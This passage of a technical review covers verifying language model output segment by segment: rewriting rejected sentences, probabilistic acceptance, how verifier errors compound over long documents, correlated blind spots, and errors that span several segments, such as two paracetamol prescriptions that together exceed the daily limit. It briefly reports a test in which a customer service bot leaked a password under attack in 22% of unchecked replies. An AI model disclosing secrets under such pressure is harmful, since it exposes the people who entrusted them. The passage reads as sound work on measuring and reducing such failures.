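Rewriting greatly increases the response rate. In a separate set of runs, SHARS with rewriting answered 91.8% of the questions with a precision of 69.4%. Without rewriting, one rejected claim was enough to discard the whole sentence. Precision rose to 73.5%, but the response rate fell to 54.4% and the runs took 1.6 times as long. These results would be expected from a generator whose claims are right about half the time. If each claim has a 52% chance of being right, independently of the others, only 14% of sentences with three claims are entirely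 correct.

After rejecting a sentence, SHARS keeps it in the generator's input until the generator has written the next one, then removes it. This makes the generator less likely to repeat the same claim in new words. With rewriting on, precision was 69.4% with this method and 64.8% with ordinary redrawing, but this method's response rate was about four points lower. The new sentence may also depend on the removed one, for example by starting with "That award".

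It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from semantic entropy. Papernotes reports that SHARS still reached 70.1% precision with a simpler verifier based on token-level entropy. But *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that a model's output probabilities and entropy, used alone, separate true from false claims in long answers no better than guessing. The results may differ because SHARS uses questions with short answers, where such signals work better. Alternatively, rewriting and moving on may help even when the verdicts are poor. A control with random verdicts, like the one Botta and colleagues used in their coding experiment, would help decide between these explanations.

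The procedure also needs a lot of computing, which Papernotes puts at 10 to 50 times that of ordinary generation, though Self-Endorse needs two to three times as much as SHARS for the same precision. Most of the procedure's computing presumably goes to questioning. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) counts ten generations and 640 tokens for a single semantic-entropy score. Checking a sentence with three claims, at two questions per claim and ten answers per question, therefore takes 60 answers. Grouping the answers by meaning takes further computing. For long answers, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses a second language model to do this.

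FActScore checks claims one at a time. Two contradictory claims will usually lower the score, because a consistent source cannot support both, but the benchmark records an unsupported claim rather than a contradiction. If both claims are true and mislead only in combination, it records nothing. The SHARS verifier has the same limitation because it scores each claim through separate questions, and Papernotes lists logical inconsistency among the problems on which nobody has tested the method. In the discharge summary with two paracetamol prescriptions, the model would probably give the same answer every time when asked about the usual dose of either product, so both prescriptions would pass with an entropy near zero.

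### Letting a stronger model rewrite

In Streaming-VR, Ko and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence method, a second model rewrites each rejected sentence instead of the generator. The method then adds the new version to the prefix without checking it.

The verifiers were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They labeled 82% to 93% of test sentences correctly. However, GPT-4o had made the false sentences by inserting wrong information into true ones, and such errors may be easier to detect than the ones a generator makes on its own.

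The strength of the rewriting model made the largest difference. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 28.4 before correction. With a rewriter of similar size, the score was 28.6 or 28.8, and with GPT-4o it was 32.2. When the Llama model also verified and rewrote its own answers, the score fell slightly, to 28.2.

GPT-4o's corrections also produced nearly the same score whichever model had written the original answer:

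| Generator | Before correction | After GPT-4o's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.7 | 32.2 |

The procedure therefore made GPT-4o's own answers worse, which Ko and colleagues attribute to over-correction. A weaker verifier will reject some correct sentences from a strong generator, and each false rejection replaces a good sentence with an unchecked one. SHARS has less of this risk because its rewriter works from claims that have already passed verification.

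The ASQA score measures both how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer and whether the expected facts can be found in the answer. Neither measure penalizes contradictions. Ko and colleagues give an example about the television series *Foyle's War* in which, by their account, Streaming-VR corrected every error. One sentence of the corrected answer describes Sam Stewart as the main character's driver, and the next begins "However, Sam Stewart is a former driver". The answer also reports her marriage twice. Each sentence may be true of some point in the series, so a check for false statements gives no grounds for rejecting any of them.

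### Accepting a segment with some probability

A fixed threshold treats a segment that barely misses it in the same way as one that falls far short. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, use a softer rule. The generator writes a block with a fixed number of tokens, and a reward model, which gives a text a score for some desired quality, scores the text up to the end of that block. The software accepts the block with probability

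min(1, exp((r − τ) / β)),

where r is the score, τ is the threshold and β sets the tolerance for low scores. After a rejection, the generator draws another block. With τ = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the software accepts every block that brings the score to at least 0.6, but only 37% of those that bring it to 0.5 and 14% of those that bring it to 0.4. As β approaches zero, the rule turns into an ordinary threshold.

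The threshold rises linearly from the first block to the last, which keeps early rejections low. That may suit politeness, which later text can improve. For facts, the threshold seems to need to be strictest at the start, because an error in the first block becomes part of the prefix for all later text.

Quamar and colleagues tested STARS on helpful and harmless replies and on positive film reviews. Another language model compared each result with ordinary output from the same generator. The main alternative, which used the same amount of computing, was to generate roughly ten complete drafts and keep the one with the highest reward. Across six models and three sets of prompts, STARS had the higher win rate in 10 of the 18 comparisons, and the gap was never more than 3.2 percentage points. With 300 prompts per comparison, the standard error of a single win rate is about 2.6 points, so the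 two methods performed about equally well. On the film reviews, STARS beat fine-tuning (further training on examples) by 9 to 15 points.

Against a much larger model with 405 billion parameters, STARS raised the win rate of two of the six models, left one unchanged and lowered the other three, one of them from 66% to 53%.

These tests do not measure truth or consistency. For the harmlessness comparisons, the researchers told the judge to consider only how harmful each reply was. One of their successful examples is a reply to a question about how to pick locks and steal. It opens with "You cannot", followed by a claim that no known method opens a lock without leaving evidence of tampering, and then "The short answer is yes, lock picking is illegal". The sentences don't fit together and the claim about tampering is doubtful, but the reply is less harmful than instructions would be.

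### Letting a larger model choose

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, choose among candidate segments instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict on each one. In their method, Chunk-Level Guided Generation, a small model writes k candidates of equal length, a larger model computes how likely it would have been to write each one, and the software keeps the highest-scoring candidate and continues from there. One version scores each candidate by its average log-probability per token under the larger model. The other subtracts the small model's average from the larger model's, which favors segments that are more probable under the larger model than under the small one. Neither version requires training a verifier.

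The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a 32-billion-parameter scorer and 32 candidates at a time. The guided methods used segments of 20 tokens.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 55.6 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| Majority vote among 32 solutions | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 |
| Larger model picks from 32 complete solutions | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 |
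| Trained verifier picks each step | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
| Larger model picks each segment | 90.4 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Same, minus the small model's score | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 |
| Larger model alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 |

The most useful comparison is between the third and fifth rows, which share a generator and a scoring rule. Choosing during writing gives 10 to 15 points more than choosing among complete solutions. On MATH, accuracy even fell from 55.8% to 52.6% when the number of complete solutions to choose from rose from 8 to 32. Chegini and Feizi conclude that the timing of the choice is what limits selection after the fact. This is strong evidence for intervening early, but the methods also differ in how many choices they make. Over a 500-token solution, the segment method chooses among 32 candidates 25 times, while the other method chooses once.

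The method is less convincing as a way to save money. With eight candidates on MATH, the kept solutions averaged 492 tokens, so the larger model scored about 3,900 tokens per problem. The larger model alone wrote 385 tokens per problem and got 78.0% right, compared with 63.2% for the guided small model. Scoring tokens in parallel is faster than writing them one by one, but the larger model still processes about ten times as many tokens when it guides the small one. When a model of 72 billion parameters guided one of 7 billion, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 63.7%, close to the 64.1% of the larger model alone.

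All five benchmarks score only the final answer. This catches some errors between segments, because a figure that changes halfway through a calculation usually makes the result wrong, but it misses inconsistencies that don't affect the result. Chegini and Feizi tested only mathematics, and most prose has no final answer that depends on everything before it.

### Stopping

Chunk-Level Guided Generation keeps the best candidate even when all the candidates are bad, whereas STARS draws new candidates until it accepts one. A closely related method, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), limits the number of draws per block and accepts the best one if none passes. This guarantees a complete text, but it adds a rejected block to the prefix as if it had passed.

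With abstention, the reader at least knows that something is missing. Partial text is more useful for some documents than for others. A biography that ends after three reliable sentences can still be used as a short biography, but a discharge summary that ends before the list of medicines is unsafe to send, so a person has to finish it. A stricter threshold therefore moves work from the reader, who would otherwise have to find the errors, to the staff who complete the unfinished documents.

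Some AI companies also run safety classifiers, which are models trained to detect dangerous content. They score a reply as the generator produces it and stop generation once the score passes a limit. These classifiers are process verifiers that can only stop the text, and because they are trained to detect harm, they let false but harmless sentences through.

### How long a segment should be

Redrawing takes less compute when segments are short. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error and the verifier never makes a mistake. The generator then writes about 1.1 tokens for each one it keeps if segments are 10 tokens long, and 2.7 if they are 100 tokens long. At 300 tokens, it writes about 20, because only 5% of segments that long contain no error.

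But short segments are hard to judge. In *DSVD*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence that so far reads "located in New". Nobody can tell whether this is wrong until the next word arrives. They also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was false. For science questions, the classifiers' AUROC was 65% before the model wrote the answer and 87% afterwards. For trivia questions, it rose from 68% to 76%.

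Their system, DSVD, therefore delays its judgment and goes back to replace text. A classifier scores each token as the model writes, and if any of the last ten scores above 0.5, the software erases all ten. It then generates five possible continuations of 20 tokens and keeps the one with the best combination of high probability and low error scores. Botta and colleagues' backtracking also erases several tokens after a rejection, but it replaces them without comparing alternatives. Because the DSVD classifier uses values that the model computes anyway, it adds only about 5% to the running time. FActScore precision rose by only 0.7, 1.8 and 2.5 points for three models, while Papernotes reports gains of 21 and 26 points for SHARS, which takes many times as much computation. This comparison is rough because the models were different.

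Chegini and Feizi measured the effect of segment length. On GSM8K and Minerva Math, accuracy was stable or best with segments of 10 or 20 tokens and began to decline at 50, while on MATH it peaked at 50. Accuracy dropped sharply on all three at 2,048 tokens, where a segment holds the entire solution. Short segments work here partly because the scorer only has to rank candidates that continue the same text. Deciding whether a claim is true usually requires seeing the whole claim.

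Dividing the text at natural boundaries solves that problem but can make a segment's score depend on its length. Chegini and Feizi found that the larger model gave longer reasoning steps higher scores, even after averaging over tokens, so choosing steps by score would favor long ones regardless of quality. This affects methods that compare likelihoods much more than SHARS or Streaming-VR, which judge each sentence on its content. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) uses the model's uncertainty about the next token to decide where a segment ends. Quamar and colleagues chose fixed blocks instead to avoid the extra computation.

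For factual prose, the sentence is a reasonable compromise, since it normally contains at least one complete claim and takes little computation to replace. However, nearly all relations between claims extend beyond a single sentence. A document of 20 sentences contains 190 pairs of sentences. A verifier that reads one sentence at a time can compare none of those pairs, and one that reads segments of five sentences can compare only 40. The two paracetamol prescriptions would fall within one segment only if the generator happened to write them close together, and even then the verifier would have to add up the doses. Giving the verifier the whole prefix lets it compare each segment with earlier sentences without making the segments longer, but none of the benchmarks used for these systems was designed to test whether it then detects a conflict.

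## How a verifier's mistakes add up over a document

A verifier that judges nearly every segment correctly can still let errors through in many documents, because each additional segment is another chance for a mistake. A hospital that sends out discharge summaries, for example, needs to know how many of them contain an error. That number depends on the length of the summaries as well as the verifier's error rate per segment.

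### An example with 40 segments

Suppose a document has 40 segments and 5% of the generator's segment drafts contain a local error, one that a checker can confirm from a single segment and the source material. The verifier passes 10% of the bad drafts and 95% of the good ones. The software generates new drafts of each segment until one passes.

Of every 10,000 segment drafts, 500 are bad, and the verifier passes 50 of them. It also passes 9,025 of the 9,500 good ones, so 50 of the 9,075 drafts that pass are bad, or 0.55%. Allowing more redraws does not lower this share, because every draft that passes has the same chance of being bad. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the general rule that a check multiplies the odds that a text is correct by the ratio of the verifier's pass rate for good texts to its pass rate for bad ones. Here that ratio is 9.5, so the odds rise from 19:1 to about 180:1.

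If errors in different segments are independent, the probability that all 40 segments are free of local errors is 0.9945^40, or 80%. The other 20% of documents contain at least one local error, compared with 87% without checking. The verifier reduces the error rate per segment by a factor of nine, but it reduces the share of documents with errors by a factor of only about four, and this advantage shrinks as documents get longer.

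| Segments | Documents with a local error, unchecked | Documents with a local error, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 40 | 87% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 42% |

Independence is a strong assumption, but the true share of faulty documents can't be much higher than the estimate it gives. Aksu's rule for work done in stages limits that share to the sum of the error rates, which is 22% here, however the errors are related. The share can be far lower if errors cluster. When one patient's record is confusing, for example, a single summary may contain five errors while the next four contain none.

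Snowballing, where an early error causes later ones, does not change the 20% if the 5% refers to drafts that follow correct text. A document counts as faulty from its first error onwards, so the later errors only make an already faulty document worse.

The calculation also leaves out every cross-segment error. In the discharge summary with two paracetamol prescriptions, both prescriptions count as good segments, and the document counts as correct.

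If a hospital wants at most 1% of its 40-segment summaries to contain a local error, an error rate of 1%/40 = 0.025% per accepted segment is enough, whether or not the errors are independent. The error rate of the verifier in the example is 22 times that.

### How often real verifiers pass an error

The 10% in the example is an assumption. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured the rate on school mathematics problems in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. Models of different sizes solved the problems, and GPT-4o mini judged each solution without seeing the correct answer. GPT-4o mini passed 12% of the wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler errors, although the rates for the three largest models were too close to rank.

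With a false acceptance rate of 55% and everything else unchanged, 70% of the 40-segment documents would contain a local error. A stronger generator also makes fewer errors. To bring the share of documents with a local error back to 20%, it would have to write bad drafts less than 1% of the time instead of 5%.

A stronger verifier passes fewer wrong solutions, but it can also reject correct ones. On harder problems, with a 7-billion-parameter generator, GPT-4o mini passed 42% of the wrong solutions, while GPT-4.1 passed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly one correct solution in seven. At GPT-4.1's two error rates, about 12% of the documents in the example would still contain an error.

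None of this can be detected from the verifier's records. Rajput and colleagues also ran a system that sent out a small model's answer if the verifier passed it and a stronger model's answer if not, then retrained the small model on the replacements. The retraining made the small model worse. The true error rate of the answers sent out ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate estimated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3%. The verdicts are even less informative in segment-by-segment generation, because the verifier has approved every segment in the finished document, so somebody has to check a sample of documents by other means.

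The sample used to measure a verifier's error rate should come from the working system. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) points out that a verifier's earlier decisions affect the text it sees later, so a guarantee has to cover the text that the generator and verifier produce together. An error rate measured on ordinary drafts may not hold for drafts that continue from text the verifier has already accepted.

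### Adding more votes

One response is to check each segment several times. If the checks were independent, two per segment would leave 2.3% of documents in the 40-segment example with a local error, and three would leave 0.25%. A document ten times as long would need only one more check per segment to stay under the 1% target.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a version of this idea on single answers. The generator proposes an answer, and n copies of a checker vote on it. The copies use the same model and instructions but can vote differently because their output is random. If at least k approve, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the generator proposes another.

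Suppose a checker approves a given kind of answer with probability a. The chance that the answer collects enough votes is

p(a) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, p_b and p_g the chances that a bad and a good answer pass the vote, and c the cost of one check relative to one draft. Then

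failure rate = b·p_b / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g)

cost per answer = (1 + n·c) / (b·p_b + (1 − b)·p_g).

The main test used one algebra question. GPT-4o mini nearly always solved it at first, but when the user insisted on a plausible wrong answer, the model's second reply was wrong 62 times out of 100. A checker approved 73% of the correct replies and 21% of the wrong ones, and each check cost 29% as much as a draft. With six checkers, the system sampled 2,405 replies to get 1,000 approved ones, and 15.6% of the approved replies were wrong. Each approved reply cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second test, a customer service bot revealed a password in 22% of its unchecked replies to one attack and in 3.2% of its approved ones.

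The paper gives the threshold in these tests as four approvals out of six, but the results fit a threshold of three. For the algebra question, the formulas predict 15.4% wrong replies at 6.5 times the computation with three approvals, and 3.7% at 8.8 times with four. In the earlier version, Watts and Sokol (2024), the system redraws after four disapprovals, so three approvals are enough, which explains the difference.

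Watts and Sokol then used the formulas to estimate the effect of adding more checkers. Using average approval rates, they estimated that cutting the failure rate on the algebra question to one in a trillion would cost 50 times as much as an unchecked reply. A more careful estimate, which gives each sampled reply its own approval rate, is 109 times as much, because some wrong replies are more convincing than others and survive many votes.

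They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as compute increases, if the answer with the highest approval rate is a good one. This is because, with many voters, the share who approve an answer gets close to that answer's approval rate. If the best good answer has a 90% approval rate and the most convincing bad one has 80%, a large panel with an 85% threshold almost always passes the first and rejects the second.

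If the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is bad, requiring more checkers to agree can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose 99% of answers are good and each checker approves them with probability 0.90, while the other 1% contain a mistake and each checker approves them with probability 0.95. If 50 checkers must all agree, 13% of the accepted answers are wrong. With 100 checkers, 69% are wrong.

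The good and bad answers in both tests met the condition, but each test covered only one question. The approval rates came from 100 sampled replies for the algebra question and 50 for the password. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand drafts would be missing from a sample of 100 about nine times out of ten. If the checkers always approved that mistake, the failure rate on the algebra question could not fall below about one in 400, however many checkers voted. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is huge. Their measurements support the drop from 62% to 15.6%, but not the figure of one in a trillion.

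### Errors that every check misses

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens when checks tend to miss the same errors. The paper answers a question that Aksu had left open. In Aksu's basic rule, every error has the same chance of passing each check. Han gives each error its own chance, α. If a share p of the drafts is correct and the verifier never rejects a correct one, the share of correct texts among those that pass k checks is

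r = p / (p + (1 − p)·m),

where m is the average of α to the power k over all the generator's errors.

This average falls more slowly than it would if the checks were independent. The first check removes mostly the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for each later check are harder. If some errors have α = 1, no number of checks removes them, and this blind spot puts an upper limit on reliability. If half of all drafts are wrong and the verifier always misses the same tenth of the errors, r cannot rise above 91%.

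To see the effect on documents, suppose the verifier in the 40-segment example still passes 10% of bad drafts on average, but half of that 10% comes from a blind spot, the 5% of bad drafts that it always passes. It passes each of the other bad drafts about one time in twenty. It still passes 95% of good drafts at each check, and a segment must pass every check.

| Checks per segment | Faulty documents if checks are independent | Faulty documents with the blind spot |
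|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 10 | practically none | 16% |
| 20 | practically none | 25% |

One check gives the same result in both cases, so a test with one check cannot distinguish them. The second check helps in both. From the third check on, the accepted text becomes less reliable in the case with the blind spot, because each check rejects a few more good drafts while the undetectable errors always pass. The table shows that false rejections can make the accepted text less reliable even when the system redraws after a rejection, since some of the redrawn segments contain undetectable errors. This contradicts Han, who writes that false rejections in such a system add time but do not reduce reliability.

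Even if the verifier has no absolute blind spot, reliability also suffers when some errors are harder to catch than others. In Han's first example, half the drafts are wrong, each check passes 30% of the errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted texts are wrong, 20 times as many as independence predicts. After ten checks, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many as independence predicts. In Han's second example, the verifier is also inconsistent about correct texts and passes 67% of them on average. Reliability peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20 checks.

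To measure the correlation, a developer can collect the generator's own errors and have the verifier judge each one twice. If the verifier passes the same errors both times, more checks will add little. Finding the ceiling takes far more verdicts. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were too few to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were enough. All the paper's data are simulated, and Han knows of no measurement of this correlation on a real generator and verifier.

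Han cites other evidence that blind spots are common. In a 2025 study by Ken Tsui, 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own output but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Similarly, in the snowballing experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a fresh session. Running the verifier in a fresh session may therefore remove part of the blind spot with almost no overhead.

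Using different models helps less than you might hope. Han also cites work by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A check that uses different evidence, such as looking up a dose in a database, is more likely to catch errors that a language model misses.

Aksu proves that no combination of verifiers can do better than the best possible decision based on the evidence they read. If every verifier reads one segment at a time, none of them can detect the problem with the second paracetamol prescription.

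### Small errors in a score

Instead of returning a yes or a no, the verifier can estimate the prefix's value. The software can then weight each possible next segment by the generator's probability times that value. This gives the right distribution when the values are exact, but Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which the errors in the estimate look harmless and the method still fails.

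In the first example, a text is a string of the letters a, b and c. The generator picks each letter with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. Acceptable texts should therefore contain a and b equally often. The verifier's estimate is correct unless the newest letter is an a, in which case it is slightly too high.

If the estimate is 10% too high, the method picks the letter a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters will then have about 52 a's instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. A string of 10,000 will have about 5,240 instead of 5,000, which is far outside the normal variation of about 50 either way. On a scale where 1 means no overlap with the correct distribution, the distortion is about 0.2 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distortion grows at least in proportion to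 the size of the error times the square root of the length, until it nears its maximum.

Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the distortion grows without adding false statements. Similarly, if a verifier slightly prefers short sentences, the preference is hard to detect in any one choice, but a long report may end up with a style that the generator would almost never have produced by itself.

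In the second example, the verifier's values are exact but come one step late. Each text is a string of zeros and ones, and texts with more ones score higher, so that in the correct distribution each position is a one 73% of the time. After each new bit, the verifier returns the value of the text without that bit. A zero and a one therefore get the same value, and the method picks each with 50% probability.

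Delays like this are common in prose, as in the sentence that breaks off after "located in New". A method that only moves forward cannot revise an earlier choice based on the next word.

### A random walk that sometimes goes back

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, has the software erase its last step with a probability that depends on the verifier's scores. A step can be a token or a longer segment.

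1. Start with an empty text.
2. Give the option of erasing the last segment a weight equal to the current text's estimated value.
3. Give each possible next segment a weight equal to the generator's probability for it times the estimated value of the text with that segment added.
4. Choose one of these options at random, in proportion to the weights, and repeat.

For example, suppose the current text has a value of 0.5 and two equally likely next segments would lead to values of 0.8 and 0.2. The weights are 0.5 for going back, 0.4 for the first segment and 0.1 for the second, so the walk goes back half the time. If both segments would instead lead to a value of 0.05, the weights for going forward add up to only 0.05, and the walk goes back 91% of the time. The walk can therefore still remove a segment that caused a problem when the verifier detects the problem only later.

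The estimates for unfinished text affect how fast the walk moves, but not which finished texts it visits most often in the long run. This is because each connection between a text and its extension has the same weight in both directions, after accounting for how likely the generator is to write the text. A finished text connects only to the text one segment shorter, so its long-run share depends only on the generator's probability for it and its own final score.

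The main theorem requires an exact final score and an estimated value for every unfinished text that is within a fixed factor of the true value. For a text of H segments, the number of steps the walk needs to come as close as desired to the correct distribution then grows roughly with H², compared with H for a method that only moves forward. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the number of steps is 16 times as high, but it grows no faster with length. The walk may stop at an unfinished text and need to run again, which raises the total to about H³. A known refinement brings it back to about H².

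The second condition excludes the plain yes-or-no verifier of the 40-segment example. If an accepted error makes the document unacceptable, the true value of the prefix is zero, and no positive estimate is within a fixed factor of zero. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that does not need an exact final score and requires estimates to be accurate only on average, in a sense that still limits very large errors. Most of the texts the walk should produce then have a reasonable chance of appearing, though not in the right proportions, and the bound on the number of steps grows with H⁵. A small mean squared error, the usual goal of training, is not enough to guarantee even this weaker result.

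*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) reports the same pattern in a version for continuous data. Larger verifier errors slowed the method down, but it still reached about the same accuracy.

### Tests of the random walk

In the most informative experiment, a small model had to complete a string of brackets from an unusual beginning. The researchers trained a verifier on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 new ones with each method. These are some of the results:

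| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Value-guided, forward only | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of eight candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

The version with momentum tends to keep moving in the same direction, which wastes fewer steps. Going back helps, as VGB produced correct text far more often than the forward-only method with the same verifier. Keeping the best of eight candidates for each token produced correct text slightly more often still, but with little variety, giving only 18 different correct completions. On this evidence, someone who needs only one correct text would have little reason to choose the random walk.

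Keeping the highest-scoring candidate carries a different risk, because a high score may reflect a mistake by the verifier. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues warn in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) that several searches guided by the same verifier can all end up at the same wrong answer. Their method accepts each step with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether the text so far can still lead to a correct answer. It writes several solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the final answer. The method had higher average accuracy than those they compared it with, but the vote needs short answers that a program can compare, which a discharge summary doesn't have.

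Other experiments tested VGB's main purpose, producing acceptable texts in the right proportions. With trained verifiers on the task with the letters a, b and c, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than the forward-only method, and its advantage grew with length. In another task, the verifier could recognise a mistake only one position after it happened, which broke the conditions of the theorem. VGB still found acceptable texts faster than the forward-only method for most of the verifier's training. When a language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, but differences in data types and variety were within the margin of error. No text in these experiments was longer than 50 tokens.

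Most of these tasks also had a program that could score the finished text exactly. In the bracket experiment in the table, VGB ran without this program, and 6.8% of its completions were wrong. No such program exists for discharge summaries, so the final score would have to come from a check that finds every error in the complete document, including conflicts between segments.

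## Errors that no single segment contains

The two paracetamol prescriptions in the discharge summary are wrong only in combination. A verifier cannot find such an error in any single segment, so "error" needs a definition that refers to several segments at once.

### A definition

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies groups of claims that cannot all be true. It uses a term from logic, "minimal unsatisfiable subset", for a group that is inconsistent as a whole even though every smaller group within it is consistent.

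The definition for documents is slightly wider because documents must meet other requirements besides consistency, such as dose limits. A set of segments is compatible if at least one acceptable document contains all of them, each in its place. A cross-segment error is an incompatible set of two or more segments whose smaller subsets are all compatible.

An acceptable summary could include either the paracetamol tablets or the cold remedy, but not both, because together they come to 6 g of paracetamol a day and the limit is 4 g. The diagnosis is not part of the error, since the two prescriptions conflict whatever the diagnosis is. A segment with a local error, such as a tablet dose of 10 g, is never part of a cross-segment error either, because no acceptable document contains it.

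Some of these errors involve more than two segments. Suppose a grant application may ask for at most £100,000, and three sections ask for £60,000 for staff, £30,000 for equipment and £20,000 for travel. Any two of these requests fit under the limit, but all three come to £110,000, so a verifier that compared the sections two at a time would find nothing wrong. He et al. prove that for every N from 3 upwards, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which each pair is consistent but the whole set is not.

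Another of their constructions is a list of claims about a row of light switches. Each claim states whether one switch is in the same position as the switch before it or in the opposite position, and a final claim states that the last switch matches the first. The claims can all be true only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any one claim from "same" to "opposite" therefore makes a consistent list inconsistent, so somebody who reads all but one of the claims cannot tell whether the list is consistent.

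### Snowballing and missing context

Snowballing describes where errors come from, and each snowballed error may be false by itself, like the claim that 9,677 equals 13 × 745. Snowballed errors usually agree with one another but contradict the source or the facts. A cross-segment error is in how the segments relate to one another, and each segment may agree with the source.

A sentence that merely needs context is also different from a cross-segment error. Nobody can judge "Continue this for seven days" without the sentence before it, but that does not make it an error. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true. In its example, a fact-checker who sees only a claim about a John Smith and government regulations may find evidence that Smith opposed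 regulations in some other field, such as healthcare, and conclude that the claim is false, although this evidence does not contradict the original sentence. Reading more of the document corrects this false rejection, whereas with a cross-segment error it reveals a problem in parts that each looked fine alone.

### Six kinds

The table gives one example of each kind.

| Kind | One segment | Another segment | Problem |
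|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The tenant may end the lease at any time with one month's notice. | Neither party may end the lease before 31 December 2028. | A tenant who gives notice in 2027 is both free to leave and bound to stay. |
| Total over a limit | Paracetamol tablets, 4 g a day | A cold remedy containing 2 g of paracetamol a day | The patient takes 6 g, and the limit is 4 g. |
| Term in two senses | A proof shows that some natural number n solves an equation, and counts 0 as a natural number. | The proof divides by n, because natural numbers start at 1. | If n is 0, the division is impossible. |
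| Misleading order | Ms Khan complained about her manager. | The manager gave her a poor review. | The review came first, but the text suggests revenge. |
| False impression | The firm recalled its heaters in March. | Fire destroyed two houses on Mill Road that month. | The heaters had nothing to do with the fires. |
| Omission | Nine sections of a leaflet explain an operation and the recovery. | The tenth explains where to park. | No section mentions the risk of bleeding, which the hospital requires. |

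Several of these errors occur together in mathematics. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent AI system for mathematics research, lists ways a proof can fail even though each section is plausible. Definitions may change from one section to the next, a section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, a case may be missing, or the conclusion may differ from the statement to be proved.

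In the fourth and fifth rows, no sentence states anything false, but the reader infers something that is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites Chan and colleagues, who observe that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support. A proof checker can establish what follows from a text, but not what readers will infer from it. The survey treats sound but misleading claims as a limit on the methods it covers.

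The omission fits the definition slightly oddly, because it involves the whole document. The leaflet would be acceptable if any one of its ten sections mentioned the bleeding, so any nine sections are compatible with each other, and only the full set of ten is not. This assumes that the leaflet has exactly ten sections. If it could have more, the end of the text must also count as a segment, because a later section could still give the warning.

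### True facts about different people

Chiang and Lee (2024) showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that language models combine true statements into text that is false as a whole, without anyone asking them to. They collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by two or more people (4.6 on average). For each name, a search program fetched five short Wikipedia passages, often about several of these people, and a model wrote a biography from the passages.

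Dick Hanley is the name of both a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. A Llama model with 13 billion parameters combined them in a biography of one Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, gives the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim for one Hanley or the other. Each date is correct for one of the men, so the error is visible only when the two dates are checked together.

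Chiang and Lee therefore changed the score. Their version, D-FActScore, works in three steps.

1. Split the paragraph into separate claims.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the one person in Wikipedia who best fits each group, and check the whole group against that person's page only.

Three annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think a paragraph describes and how many it actually draws on.

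| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People in the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
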